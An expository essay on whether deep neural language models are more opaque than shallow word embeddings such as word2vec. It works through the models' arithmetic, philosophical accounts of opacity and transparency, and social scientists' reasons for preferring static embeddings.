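# The black-box objection to neural language models and the case for shallow word embeddings

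## Word embeddings, recurrent networks and the argument about them

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model of language. Programs compute these lists from large collections of text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The best-known program is word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013. Sociologists have adopted it to study texts. In *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) trained it on New York Times articles to find out how the newspaper's language links obesity to gender, morality, health and social class.

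Word2vec is a shallow model, meaning that it performs few steps between input and output. Deep networks perform many more, and they can take in whole sentences and documents rather than single words. They also face the black-box objection, which holds that people should avoid or distrust a neural network because nobody, including its makers, can say how it reaches its outputs. Some researchers who study text give this as their reason for continuing to use word2vec. Judging that choice requires some knowledge of what the two kinds of model compute.

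### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a large calculation made up of small ones called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into an output of 0.70.

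Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them. Hidden layers let a network compute functions that a single unit cannot. For example, suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute this, but a network with two hidden units can. One hidden unit adds the inputs, the other gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit subtracts twice the second result from the first. Anyone can say what each of these units is for, because a person chose the weights.

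The fixed function has to be non-linear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a non-linear function between layers, a stack of them can compute only what a single layer could.

Nobody chooses the weights in a working network. They usually start out as random numbers. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster compare the process to looking for the lowest point on foot in a landscape full of valleys. Engineers write the layout and the training procedure, and they can print out any of the weights, but the values come from training on the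 data. Llama 3.1 405B, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use as an example of scale, has 405 billion weights and biases and was trained on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

### Words as vectors

A vector is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The simplest word vectors are counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often certain words appear near others in Wikipedia. Near *cherry* they find *pie* 442 times and *computer* twice, which gives the vector (442, 2). *Digital* gets (5, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3325). On a graph with the count for *pie* on the horizontal axis and the count for *computer* on the vertical axis, the arrow for *cherry* is almost horizontal and the other two are almost vertical. The arrow for *information* is about twice as long as the one for *digital*.

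The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For *digital* and *information* it is 5 × 5 + 1670 × 3325, or 5,552,775, and for *cherry* and *information* it is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3325, or 8,860. A high dot product means that both vectors have large entries in the same places. But the dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, and common words have long vectors because they have more neighbours of every sort. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Digital* and *information* score above 0.99, and *cherry* and *information* score about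 0.006.

Word2vec relies entirely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed this idea in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never seen the word, but finds it sautéed with garlic, served over rice and described as having leaves, will guess that it is a green vegetable like spinach, because *spinach* appears in similar contexts.

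Count vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so they run to tens of thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is labelled with its word, such as *pie* or *computer*. Word2vec's vectors are far shorter, typically between 50 and 1,000 numbers, but their entries have no such labels.

### What word2vec does

Word2vec learns its vectors by predicting words in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

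The usual form of skip-gram comes from a second paper by largely the same team, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Suppose the text contains the words "a tablespoon of apricot jam". The program takes *apricot* and *jam* as a true pair and draws some random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, to make false pairs with *apricot*. Every word starts with random vectors. For a word with vector w and a possible neighbour with vector c, the model's estimate of the probability that the pair is genuine is

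P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where c·w is the dot product. Training then changes the numbers slightly so that *apricot* and *jam* have a higher dot product, and *apricot* and *Tolstoy* a lower one. After some billions of words, words that share many neighbours have drifted into the same region. Nobody has any use for the guesses themselves. Researchers discard that part and keep the vectors. (Each word in fact has two, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour; users either add them together or drop the second.)

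This model is a neural network with one hidden layer. The input has a slot for each word in the vocabulary, and switching on the slot for *apricot* passes that word's weights to the hidden layer, which applies no non-linear function and so leaves them unchanged. A word's vector is therefore its own row of weights. Researchers describe the same arithmetic in different ways. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster refer to a hidden layer without a non-linearity, while Mikolov and colleagues call it a "projection layer" and count their models as having no hidden layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe the model as a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that they elsewhere class as a one-layer network.

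Mikolov and colleagues left out the non-linear layer because it took up most of the computing time in earlier networks. They accepted that the simpler model might represent the data less precisely, since it could learn from much more of it. A single machine could train the model on more than 100 billion words in a day, whereas the recurrent network they used for comparison had needed about eight weeks on one processor for 320 million.

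The result is a static embedding, a single vector for each word that stays the same in every sentence. *Bank*, for example, has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network can tell the two banks apart, because it reads a text one word at a time and carries along a running record of what it has read. That record, the hidden state, is itself a vector. At each word the network computes a new state from the current word and the previous state:

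h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the vector of the word at position t, h_(t-1) is the state after the previous word, W and U are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of biases. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W, U and b for every word of the text.

The previous state came out of this formula too, one step earlier, so it already contains the previous word and the state before that. Written out for the third word of a text, the formula becomes

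h_3 = tanh(W tanh(W tanh(W h_0 + U x_1 + b) + U x_2 + b) + U x_3 + b)

with the first word buried three layers down. In this sense a recurrent network is as deep as its text is long.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let the state be a single number that starts at 0, with W = 0.8, U = 1 and b = 0, and let *river* be 1, *money* −1 and *bank* 0.2. After "river bank" the state is 0.67, and after "money bank" it is −0.39. The network reaches different states even though the vector for *bank* is the same both times. A vector that the network computes afresh for each occurrence of a word, using the text around it, is called a contextual embedding.

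Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their chapter on recurrent networks that the state can in principle hold information from the beginning of a text. They also call these networks "difficult to reason about and to train". Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that recurrent networks, even improved kinds such as the LSTM, have trouble with long texts in practice.

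According to Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, the transformer has replaced nearly every other network design for language since 2017. A transformer processes the words of a text in parallel and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook covers transformers in its first volume and recurrent networks in its second, among the advanced topics.

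### The argument in five claims

The case for choosing word2vec over a deep network on grounds of opacity needs all of the following:

1. Deep networks are opaque even to their makers.
2. Shallow embedding models are not opaque, or are less so.
3. What a researcher reads off a shallow model means what it seems to mean.
4. The shallow model is good enough for the question the researcher is asking.
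5. Nobody can open deep models well enough to remove the difference.

The most familiar objection to deep networks is that they are opaque, and people who build language technology raise it too. Popescu-Belis writes that the better the models get at using language, the less their creators seem to understand how that is possible. But the same essay describes the models' structure and learning mechanisms as well understood, so what is not understood must be how these produce the ability to use language.

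Word2vec is a neural network, and it learns its weights in training, just as a deep network does. If learned weights are enough to make a model a black box, word2vec is one too. Anyone who applies the objection only to deep networks needs another reason, and size isn't one. In one experiment, Mikolov and colleagues used a vocabulary of 692,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers. With two vectors per word, that makes about 415 million learned numbers. The recurrent network in their earlier comparison had 640 hidden units, so its table W, the part that makes it recurrent, held 640 × 640 weights, or 409,600.

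A better reason is that word2vec's output is easier to trace back to its weights. Word2vec scores a pair of words with a dot product, a sum with one term for each position in the vector, and anyone can write down what each term contributes. In a recurrent network, the influence of an early word passes through tanh again at every later word, so how much it counts depends on all the words that follow. This is a real difference in how the models compute a score from their weights, but it doesn't explain why training produces useful vectors. *word2vec Explained* (2014), which derives the skip-gram objective, begins its section on why the method produces good word representations with "Good question. We don't really know." Work from the same year gave part of an answer by relating the vectors to pointwise mutual information, a statistic that can be computed by counting.

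A researcher could follow every step of the arithmetic and still misread the result. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster draw lines through the vector space, such as one from masculine to feminine, and score words like *obese* by their position on each line. They acknowledge that the model's own axes are arbitrary and that a meaningful direction is likely to be some combination of them. A word's position on such a line may measure a cultural association, or it may partly measure something else about the texts. This measurement problem can arise as easily with a transparent model as with an opaque one.

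The shallow model did better than the deep alternative of its day on some questions. Mikolov and colleagues tested word vectors on analogies, such as which word is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*. The program takes the vector for *biggest*, subtracts *big*, adds *small* and finds the nearest word by cosine. With the same training text and vectors of the same length, skip-gram answered 55% of the questions about meaning correctly, and the recurrent network's word vectors answered 9%. On questions about grammar, the scores were 59% and 36%. The comparison somewhat favors the shallow model, because its designers were aiming at this kind of regularity and the test used only the recurrent network's fixed word vectors, not the hidden states in which it combines words. Leaving out the hidden states may not matter for a study of how a newspaper uses single words, but it matters a great deal if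 the question is who did what to whom, since word2vec has no vector for a sentence and averaging the word vectors discards word order.

The claim that deep models cannot be interpreted is the one most likely to become outdated, because it depends on how much researchers have learned about them. Someone who chose word2vec over an LSTM in 2015 relied on a different state of knowledge than someone who chooses it over a transformer now. The 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook includes a chapter on interpretability, about half of which is written.

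## What it means to say that a network is opaque to its makers

### What the makers have said

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. In April 2025 he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, whose job is to close this gap in understanding, write of large language models in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

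Statements from 2026 are similar, though not all of them concern how AI works. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that every leading AI company now has a team for working out what its own AI is doing. They also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark is about AI's effects on the world, which can be hard to predict even when a technology's workings are understood, as they were with the printing press. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, spoke more directly about how models are made. He told them that developers can't design a model's specific behaviors as they would in traditional software, and that they are "sort of growing it".

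Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved over the past year towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Two of the teams best placed to write a full account of a language model have therefore made doing so a lower priority.

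Amodei has reasons to stress how little anyone understands, since his essay calls for more interpretability research, transparency rules and export controls on chips. But the admission is also bad for Anthropic's business, because opacity keeps its products out of some markets, such as mortgage decisions that lenders must by law explain. Philosophers with no models to sell describe the situation similarly. Beisbart's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that computer scientists struggle to understand why a system gives a certain output for a given input, and why some models do so well on new data. These are separate problems, and the second is similar to one with a shallow model, since *word2vec Explained* admitted that it could not say why the method produces good vectors.

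These statements are all about present-day AI, mostly language models with billions of weights. They don't show that a recurrent network from 2015 was equally opaque, or opaque in the same way.

### What they know and what they lack

Amodei says in a footnote that makers decide the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. They also have access to every weight. For example, a small recurrent language model that predicts the next word of a text might have a vocabulary of 50,000 words, with word vectors and a hidden state of 300 numbers each. One table of 15 million numbers turns words into vectors, and another of the same size turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next word. The recurrent part between these tables consists of two smaller tables, W and U, with 90,000 weights each, and 300 biases.

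The makers of this network can stop it after any word, copy its state, and rerun the sentence with one word changed. But they can't tell by looking at the 180,300 numbers in the middle which ones make the network give *are* a higher probability than *is* after a plural subject.

Nobody chose what each unit in the network would do, whereas a person did in the earlier example with two hidden units. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that the system learns. The makers wrote the first, but they have the second only as a very long list of arithmetic steps, with no higher-level description.

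Amodei slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary software, because hand-written programs can also become opaque. Creel, a philosopher of science, discusses climate models, which people write by hand and extend over many years. When a new part doesn't fit with the old ones, programmers add a "kludge", a local fix that makes the program run but has no basis in theory. After enough of these, nobody can say exactly what algorithm the program follows. In another of Creel's cases, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and discovered coding errors that the field had missed. Still, somebody wrote each line of those programs for a reason, even a bad one, and could have explained it at the time, whereas no one ever had a reason for an individual weight in a neural network.

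### Opaque to whom

A system can be opaque to one person and clear to another, and the standard definition reflects this. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which no human can examine and justify every step.

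The definition leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step and another finds it too trivial to mention. Whether word2vec is opaque depends on which elements we count. If every step of training is relevant, then word2vec is essentially opaque to everyone, because training on a billion words makes billions of small adjustments, more than anyone could check. If the question is only how the model scores *apricot* with *jam*, the relevant elements are 600 numbers, and anyone with a calculator can know them all. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that the word "opaque" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for a property of the AI system and for the situation of the humans who deal with it.

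Creel argues that Humphreys puts too much emphasis on speed. It hardly matters that computers work too fast for anyone to follow if people can read a log of the run afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, since checking a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who checked every line might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning produces systems too large and complex for even experts to understand. Burrell attributes the last to a mismatch between optimization in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel). *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this kind of opacity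 as a variant of Humphreys's idea.

Only that mismatch can make a network opaque to its makers, but secrecy and lack of technical knowledge matter to anyone choosing a method. A sociologist who questions a company's chatbot has to accept a good deal of secrecy. Sociologists who train their own model on a newspaper archive avoid that secrecy, whether they use word2vec or a recurrent network. A shallow model can also be secret, as when someone downloads word vectors from a company that never published the texts behind them. Word2vec does require less technical knowledge, since a dot product takes a few minutes to learn and a recurrent network takes longer.

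### What there is to understand

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules and how its parts work together. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

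Run transparency is easy to overlook. When Google researchers made an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training photographs was being lifted by someone, which reading the code would not have revealed. A word2vec model can pick up similar accidents. If it is trained on a newspaper that printed the same recipe every week for ten years, it will place the words for the ingredients closer together than their general use in cooking would.

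Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks which part of a model someone claims to understand. The paper is a workshop contribution by a computer scientist, and later surveys still use its vocabulary. Lipton defines three levels of transparency:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.
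- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. For instance, can anyone prove that it will arrive at a single solution?

Simulatability can be estimated by counting the multiplications a person would have to do by hand. A word2vec model with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions has 15 million numbers in its word table and another 15 million in its table for neighbours, but scoring one pair of words takes only 300 multiplications. At ten seconds each, including the additions, a person would finish in 50 minutes. The recurrent network above needs 180,000 multiplications for each word it reads, or 3.6 million for a 20-word sentence. At the same pace, scoring one candidate for the next word would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

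Researchers usually want a list of the words most similar to *apricot*, rather than the score of one pair, and this requires comparing its vector with every other vector in the table. Even with all the vectors already scaled to the same length, the comparison takes 15 million multiplications, or about 21 years by hand. Lipton anticipates this problem by distinguishing the size of a model from the amount of work that one prediction requires. Word2vec needs very little work to score one pair, but it is too large for anyone to keep its 15 million numbers in mind.

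Creel adds that tracing one input to one output isn't enough to make a whole model transparent, because the path might happen to be easy. An input that immediately produces an error message is easy to trace, but tracing it reveals little about the rest of the program. This objection has less force for word2vec, which treats every pair the same way, and for a recurrent network, which applies the same formula to every word. In both cases, a single worked example shows how the others are computed, though not why the weights have the values they do.

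The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has changed its meaning. Lipton applies it to the learning algorithm, as does the survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), which counts the lack of a unique solution against deep models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but applies the phrase to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. By that definition, any network with published weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, is transparent.

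Lipton contrasts this with post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a model's results after the fact without showing how the model works. Creel describes a well-known example, LIME. Given a diagnosis from an opaque medical system, LIME runs variations of the case through the system, fits a small linear model to the system's outputs, and gives the doctor a short list such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". The list can be useful and can even expose mistakes, but the medical system itself did not produce it.

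Another post-hoc method is to report which examples the model treats as most similar. Lipton gives the example of word2vec, whose inventors examined it by listing the nearest neighbours of words. Such lists are much of what makes word2vec seem readable, but the same method works on a recurrent network, where one can look for the sentences whose hidden states are closest. Like LIME, the lists depend on a calculation that researchers add after training. Training compares a word's vector with the separate vectors that represent other words as neighbours in a text, and never compares the word vectors of *apricot* and *peach* with each other.

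### The two models side by side

The table applies these senses to the word2vec model and the recurrent network, which have the same vocabulary and vector length. The hand calculations assume ten seconds per multiplication.

| What a person might want to know | Word2vec | Recurrent network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What text and settings went into it (Burrell's secrecy, Creel's run transparency) | Depends on who trained it | Depends on who trained it | None |
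| How the arithmetic works (Burrell's technical literacy) | Dot products | Dot products and repeated use of tanh | Degree |
| Every step of training (Humphreys) | Impossible | Impossible | None |
| How to work out one score by hand (Lipton's simulatability) | 50 minutes | Five years for 20 words | Degree |
| What each stored number stands for (Lipton's decomposability) | Training supplies no labels | Training supplies no labels | None |
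| Whether training has a single solution (Lipton's algorithmic transparency) | It does not | It does not | None |
| How much each context word adds to a score (Creel's structural transparency) | A fixed share | A share that depends on the other words | Kind |
| What the scores estimate (Creel's functional transparency) | A statistic that people can count | A probability that people mostly cannot count | Kind |

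As the row on single solutions shows, even a model as simple as word2vec has no unique solution. Reversing the sign of the first number in every vector, in both tables, leaves every dot product unchanged. The same is true for any selection of the 300 positions, so an enormous number of different models make identical predictions. A recurrent network also has many equivalent versions, because one can reverse the sign of a hidden unit and adjust the weights around it to compensate. If the lack of a unique solution makes a model opaque, then both models are opaque.

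The models are nearly the same size, since the recurrent part adds only 0.6% to the number of weights. The difference between them is how the recurrent part combines words.

The version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours averages the neighbours' vectors. With a fixed number of neighbours, *river* therefore adds the same amount to a given word's score whatever the other neighbours are. In the one-number recurrent network from the earlier example, the effect of *river* depends on the word that follows it. The state is 0.67 after "river bank" and would be 0.20 after *bank* alone, so *river* adds 0.47. If *flood*, with an input of 1, replaces *bank*, the state is 0.92 with *river* and 0.76 without it, so *river* adds only 0.16 in the same position. One can calculate the effect of *river* in any sentence, but no single figure gives its effect in all of them. For a network with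 300 units that all feed into one another, a list of such effects would need an entry for every possible sentence.

The models also differ in kind in whether their scores can be checked against counts. Both have a mathematically defined target. Word2vec's scores approximate a statistic about how often two words occur together, while the recurrent network estimates the probability of the next word given all the words so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion pairs, and a computer can count how often each occurs and compare the result with the model. The same vocabulary allows about 10 to the power of 94 sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of them have never occurred and so can't be counted, which means the network has to work out a probability by some method of its own. When the makers of language models say there is something they don't understand, they mean this method.

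Deep networks are therefore opaque even to their makers in that nobody fully understands the procedure they have learned, and this is more true of them than of word2vec. Nobody can follow the training or say what each number means in either kind of model, so those facts do not show that deep networks are more opaque.

### Whether linear models are any clearer

Lipton denies that even linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It is the usual example of a transparent model, so it is a fair test of how much simplicity helps interpretability.

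Lipton first made the case in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay for the website KDnuggets. One of its arguments is that a model predicting diabetes from a handful of features is easy to explain, but one using a million genetic features is not, especially if the evidence is spread thinly across all of them. A summary of the five largest weights could leave out most of what the model does.

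Another argument is that a linear model's features can be harder to understand than a deep network's. Linear models often perform well only with heavily processed inputs, and a weight on a feature that nobody can describe doesn't explain much. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs make sense. Lipton cites joint work on medical records where linear models came close to recurrent networks only with hand-engineered features.

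Lipton also argues that a linear model's weights can be fragile, using flu vaccination as an example. In a made-up population of 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, 800 of the old and 200 of the young are vaccinated. Among the old, 25% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5% and 10%. Overall, 21% of the vaccinated and 14% of the unvaccinated catch flu, so a linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of plus 7 percentage points. Adding age to the model changes that weight to minus 5 points.

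The arguments about size and features succeed. A big enough linear model is not simulatable, and one with obscure features is not decomposable. The flu example is different, because nothing about the first model is hidden. Anybody can see that it adds 7 points for vaccination. Concluding from this that vaccines cause flu would be a mistake about the world, unrelated to opacity. Lipton makes this distinction in the earlier essay, noting that an interpretation might explain the model's behavior without giving much insight into causes.

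Lipton also concedes that people understand the training of linear models better and can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Lipton grants that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, but adds that no known theory requires this. Linear models of any size also have the advantage that the effect of changing a feature is the same for every input. If a feature has a weight of 3, raising it by 1 raises the output by 3, whatever the values of the other features. For a deep network, such an answer holds only near one particular input, as Lipton acknowledges in discussing maps of which pixels influence an image classifier. Lipton is therefore right that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep networks, but this doesn't mean that the two are equally hard to understand.

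Word2vec has only part of this advantage. Its score is linear in the word's vector once the neighbour's vector is fixed, but it adds up 300 unnamed quantities. A user who replaces *apricot* with *peach* changes all of them together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, counts a model as decomposable only if its inputs are readily interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight show what a feature contributes. Both assume that the features mean something to the reader.

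Word vectors can even make a transparent model less transparent. Suppose a researcher averages the word2vec vectors of each article in an archive and feeds the 300 averages into a logistic regression that predicts which articles are about health. The regression has 300 weights and a constant, few enough to print on a page, and a person could work out any prediction in an hour. But the regression might give the 217th number twice the weight of the 12th, and the researcher would still have no idea what either number measures.

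## Why researchers have preferred shallow embeddings

### Speed and convenience

Word2vec's inventors made it shallow for a practical reason. *Deep or Shallow, NLP Is Breaking Out*, a Communications of the ACM news article about language technology in 2015, quotes the team's leader, Tomas Mikolov: "Shallow models can be trained using a bigger, wider, net on much more data". A wider net has longer vectors. One of the first well-known networks of this kind had vectors of 50 numbers and took two months to train on about 600 million words. With word2vec, Mikolov could use vectors of 200 to 300 numbers, which helped on some tasks, and still train on far more text.

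Mikolov treated the vectors as an intermediate product, "not good by themselves for anything concrete". They were meant as input to another program, such as one that learns to sort reviews into positive and negative from only a few hand-labelled examples. Any interpretability sociologists find in the vectors is a by-product of a design chosen for speed.

Convenience explains much of the preference for shallow embeddings. Matsui and Ferrara (2022), in *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, surveyed how social scientists use word embeddings and attributed word2vec's popularity to "its simplicity, high user-friendliness, and longstanding usage". They also found that social scientists often write "word2vec" as if it were a single model, without saying whether they used skip-gram or the version that predicts a word from its neighbours. Researchers who had chosen word2vec because they could understand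 how it works would probably have named the version, so its "simplicity" probably had more to do with ease of use.

### Theories of culture and meaning

The sociologists Arseniev-Koehler and Foster chose word2vec because it suited their theory of how people pick up associations from what they read. They call word embeddings "parsimonious and cognitively plausible". Word2vec processes text in short excerpts, predicting a missing word and adjusting after each mistake, which they think is roughly how people learn. They contrast it with older methods that first build a table of every word's co-occurrences and then compress it, which no reader could do in their head.

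These researchers don't give the opacity of deep networks as a reason for preferring word2vec. They reject counting methods as cognitively implausible, although those methods are at least as easy to inspect. They like word2vec partly because it is a neural network and so loosely resembles a brain. They even suggest contextual embeddings for future work, since people probably reconstruct a word's meaning each time they encounter it. Their argument from cognitive plausibility could therefore favor a deep model.

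*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) examines a different theory, linguistic structuralism. Structuralists hold that a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words and that a coherent shared system lies beneath people's inconsistent usage. They also hold that one can study this system at a single point in time, much as one can describe a chess position without following the game. A static embedding fits this theory well because it gives each word a single position relative to all the others.

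Embeddings fit structuralism partly by coincidence, since engineers developed them to process language, "not to operationalize any theory of language or linguistic meaning". Critics of structuralism doubt that people share a coherent system. A static embedding can't settle that dispute by itself, because it averages a word's inconsistent uses into one position and so looks coherent whether or not people share such a system.

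For other purposes, having one vector per word is a defect. *Machines Do See Color* (2024), a guide to finding racist language in large collections of text, recommends transformers because "word vectors are static" in models like word2vec, while covert racism depends heavily on context. The guide is meant for classifying individual passages, whereas a structuralist wants to summarize a whole body of text, and opacity is not a reason for either choice of model.

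### Cost, small collections and repeated runs

*TextEssence* (Sivaraman, Perer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for comparing collections of text. The paper argues for static embeddings because they need less computing power, can be trained several times on only the texts under study, and capture "aggregate patterns" across a collection. It adds that researchers had already established what static embeddings can capture, but were still investigating this for contextual ones.

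Only the last of these reasons concerns opacity. If somebody fully explained how every transformer works, that reason would disappear, but static embeddings would still need less computing power, learn only from the texts their user supplied, and summarize a word's use across a collection. The last reason describes the state of research in 2021, and it gets weaker as people learn more about deep models.

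Social scientists often want to train a model only on the texts they are studying. Matsui and Ferrara note that researchers deliberately "overfit" their models, fitting them so closely to one body of text that they would do badly on others. Computer scientists avoid this, but a researcher who studies stereotypes in judges' writing wants the model to capture the peculiarities of those texts. A transformer already trained on much of the web brings in associations from elsewhere. Those associations come from the earlier training, though, rather than from the number of layers. A researcher could train a recurrent network from scratch on the same archive, and many social scientists use shallow word2vec vectors that Google had already trained on news articles.

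Researchers with small collections can train a static embedding, but they can't assume the result is reliable. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a word's nearest neighbours can "vary dramatically across runs of the same embedding algorithm on the same corpus", and that small collections make this worse. They tested their tool on scientific papers about COVID-19, divided by month from March to October 2020. For each month they trained ten sets of vectors for medical concepts and kept only the concepts whose five nearest neighbours were similar enough from run to run. In March, with 158 million words, 39% of the concepts passed. In April, with 41 million words, only 7% did (1,851 of 25,142).

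The associations found in shallow embeddings can vary from one trained model to the next, so researchers have to train many models to check that a result repeats. This is practical because each model takes little compute to train. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster trained 25 models, each on a random 90% of their New York Times articles, and accepted an association only if it appeared in all 25. *Obese* leaned feminine in all 25. *Flabby* leaned feminine on average but not in every model, so they did not count it. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported both as findings.

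### Interpretability as a stated reason

Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) write in *It's All Relative* that "we generally avoid using multi-layer neural networks" because interpretability is one of their main concerns. Their model scores how biased a document is, meaning how much it uses subjective language where it should be neutral. It learned from 895,957 pairs of Wikipedia article versions, from before and after an editor corrected a lack of neutrality. They also mention training time as a reason to avoid deep networks, since earlier deep models for similar tasks took between several hours and more than a day to train.

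Suresh and colleagues argue that users can find out which parts of a given text a deep network treats as biased, but can't easily tell which words indicate bias in general. The recurrent network described earlier has the same drawback, since no single number gives the effect of *river* in every sentence. Suresh and colleagues have good reason to want a general answer, because people disagree about what counts as biased, and users who can see how the model reached its result can overrule it.

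However, they make an exception for word vectors, which in some of their models come from a multi-layer network. They still use a simple method to combine the vectors into a score. Their reason for avoiding deep networks therefore applies mainly to that step, and it doesn't require the vectors to come from a shallow model. If the vectors are contextual, one can still work out what each occurrence of a word adds to the score, but that contribution can vary with context.

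Plisiecki (2026) argues more broadly in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that developers mostly judge text representations by how well they help predict or retrieve things, whereas social scientists want to measure meaning with them. He proposes four criteria for a good measuring instrument and suggests a test for each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric legibility | Distances and directions that behave in stable, interpretable ways | Check whether cosine similarities stay the same across different samples of the texts |
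| Interpretability and traceability | A way to get from a vector back to words or passages | Show people the words nearest to a direction, without saying what it should measure, and see whether they agree on what it is |
| Sensitivity to meaning | Little influence from word frequency, punctuation or the way a program splits up words | Compare strings that look different but mean the same with strings that look alike but differ in meaning |
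| Cognitive plausibility | An organization similar to that of human concepts | Check whether similarities match people's judgments best for everyday categories such as *chair*, rather than *furniture* or *kitchen chair* |

Plisiecki calls static embeddings an "unusually good" default by these standards. A researcher can average the vectors of a list of words, take the direction between two such averages and list the nearest words. Having one vector per word also removes much of the influence of capital letters, punctuation and word position. Contextual embeddings hold richer information about meaning but mix it with grammar and surface features. Different layers of the network also hold different kinds of information, so a researcher has to justify which layer to use. Plisiecki concludes that contextual embeddings are not a "drop-in replacement" for static ones in measurement.

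The essay bases this verdict on earlier research and doesn't run the four tests on either kind of embedding. The criteria also somewhat favor static embeddings, because a space scores well if it works with the simple operations that users of static embeddings already perform. Plisiecki helped develop one such method, which averages existing word vectors to measure how individuals differ in what they mean by a concept.

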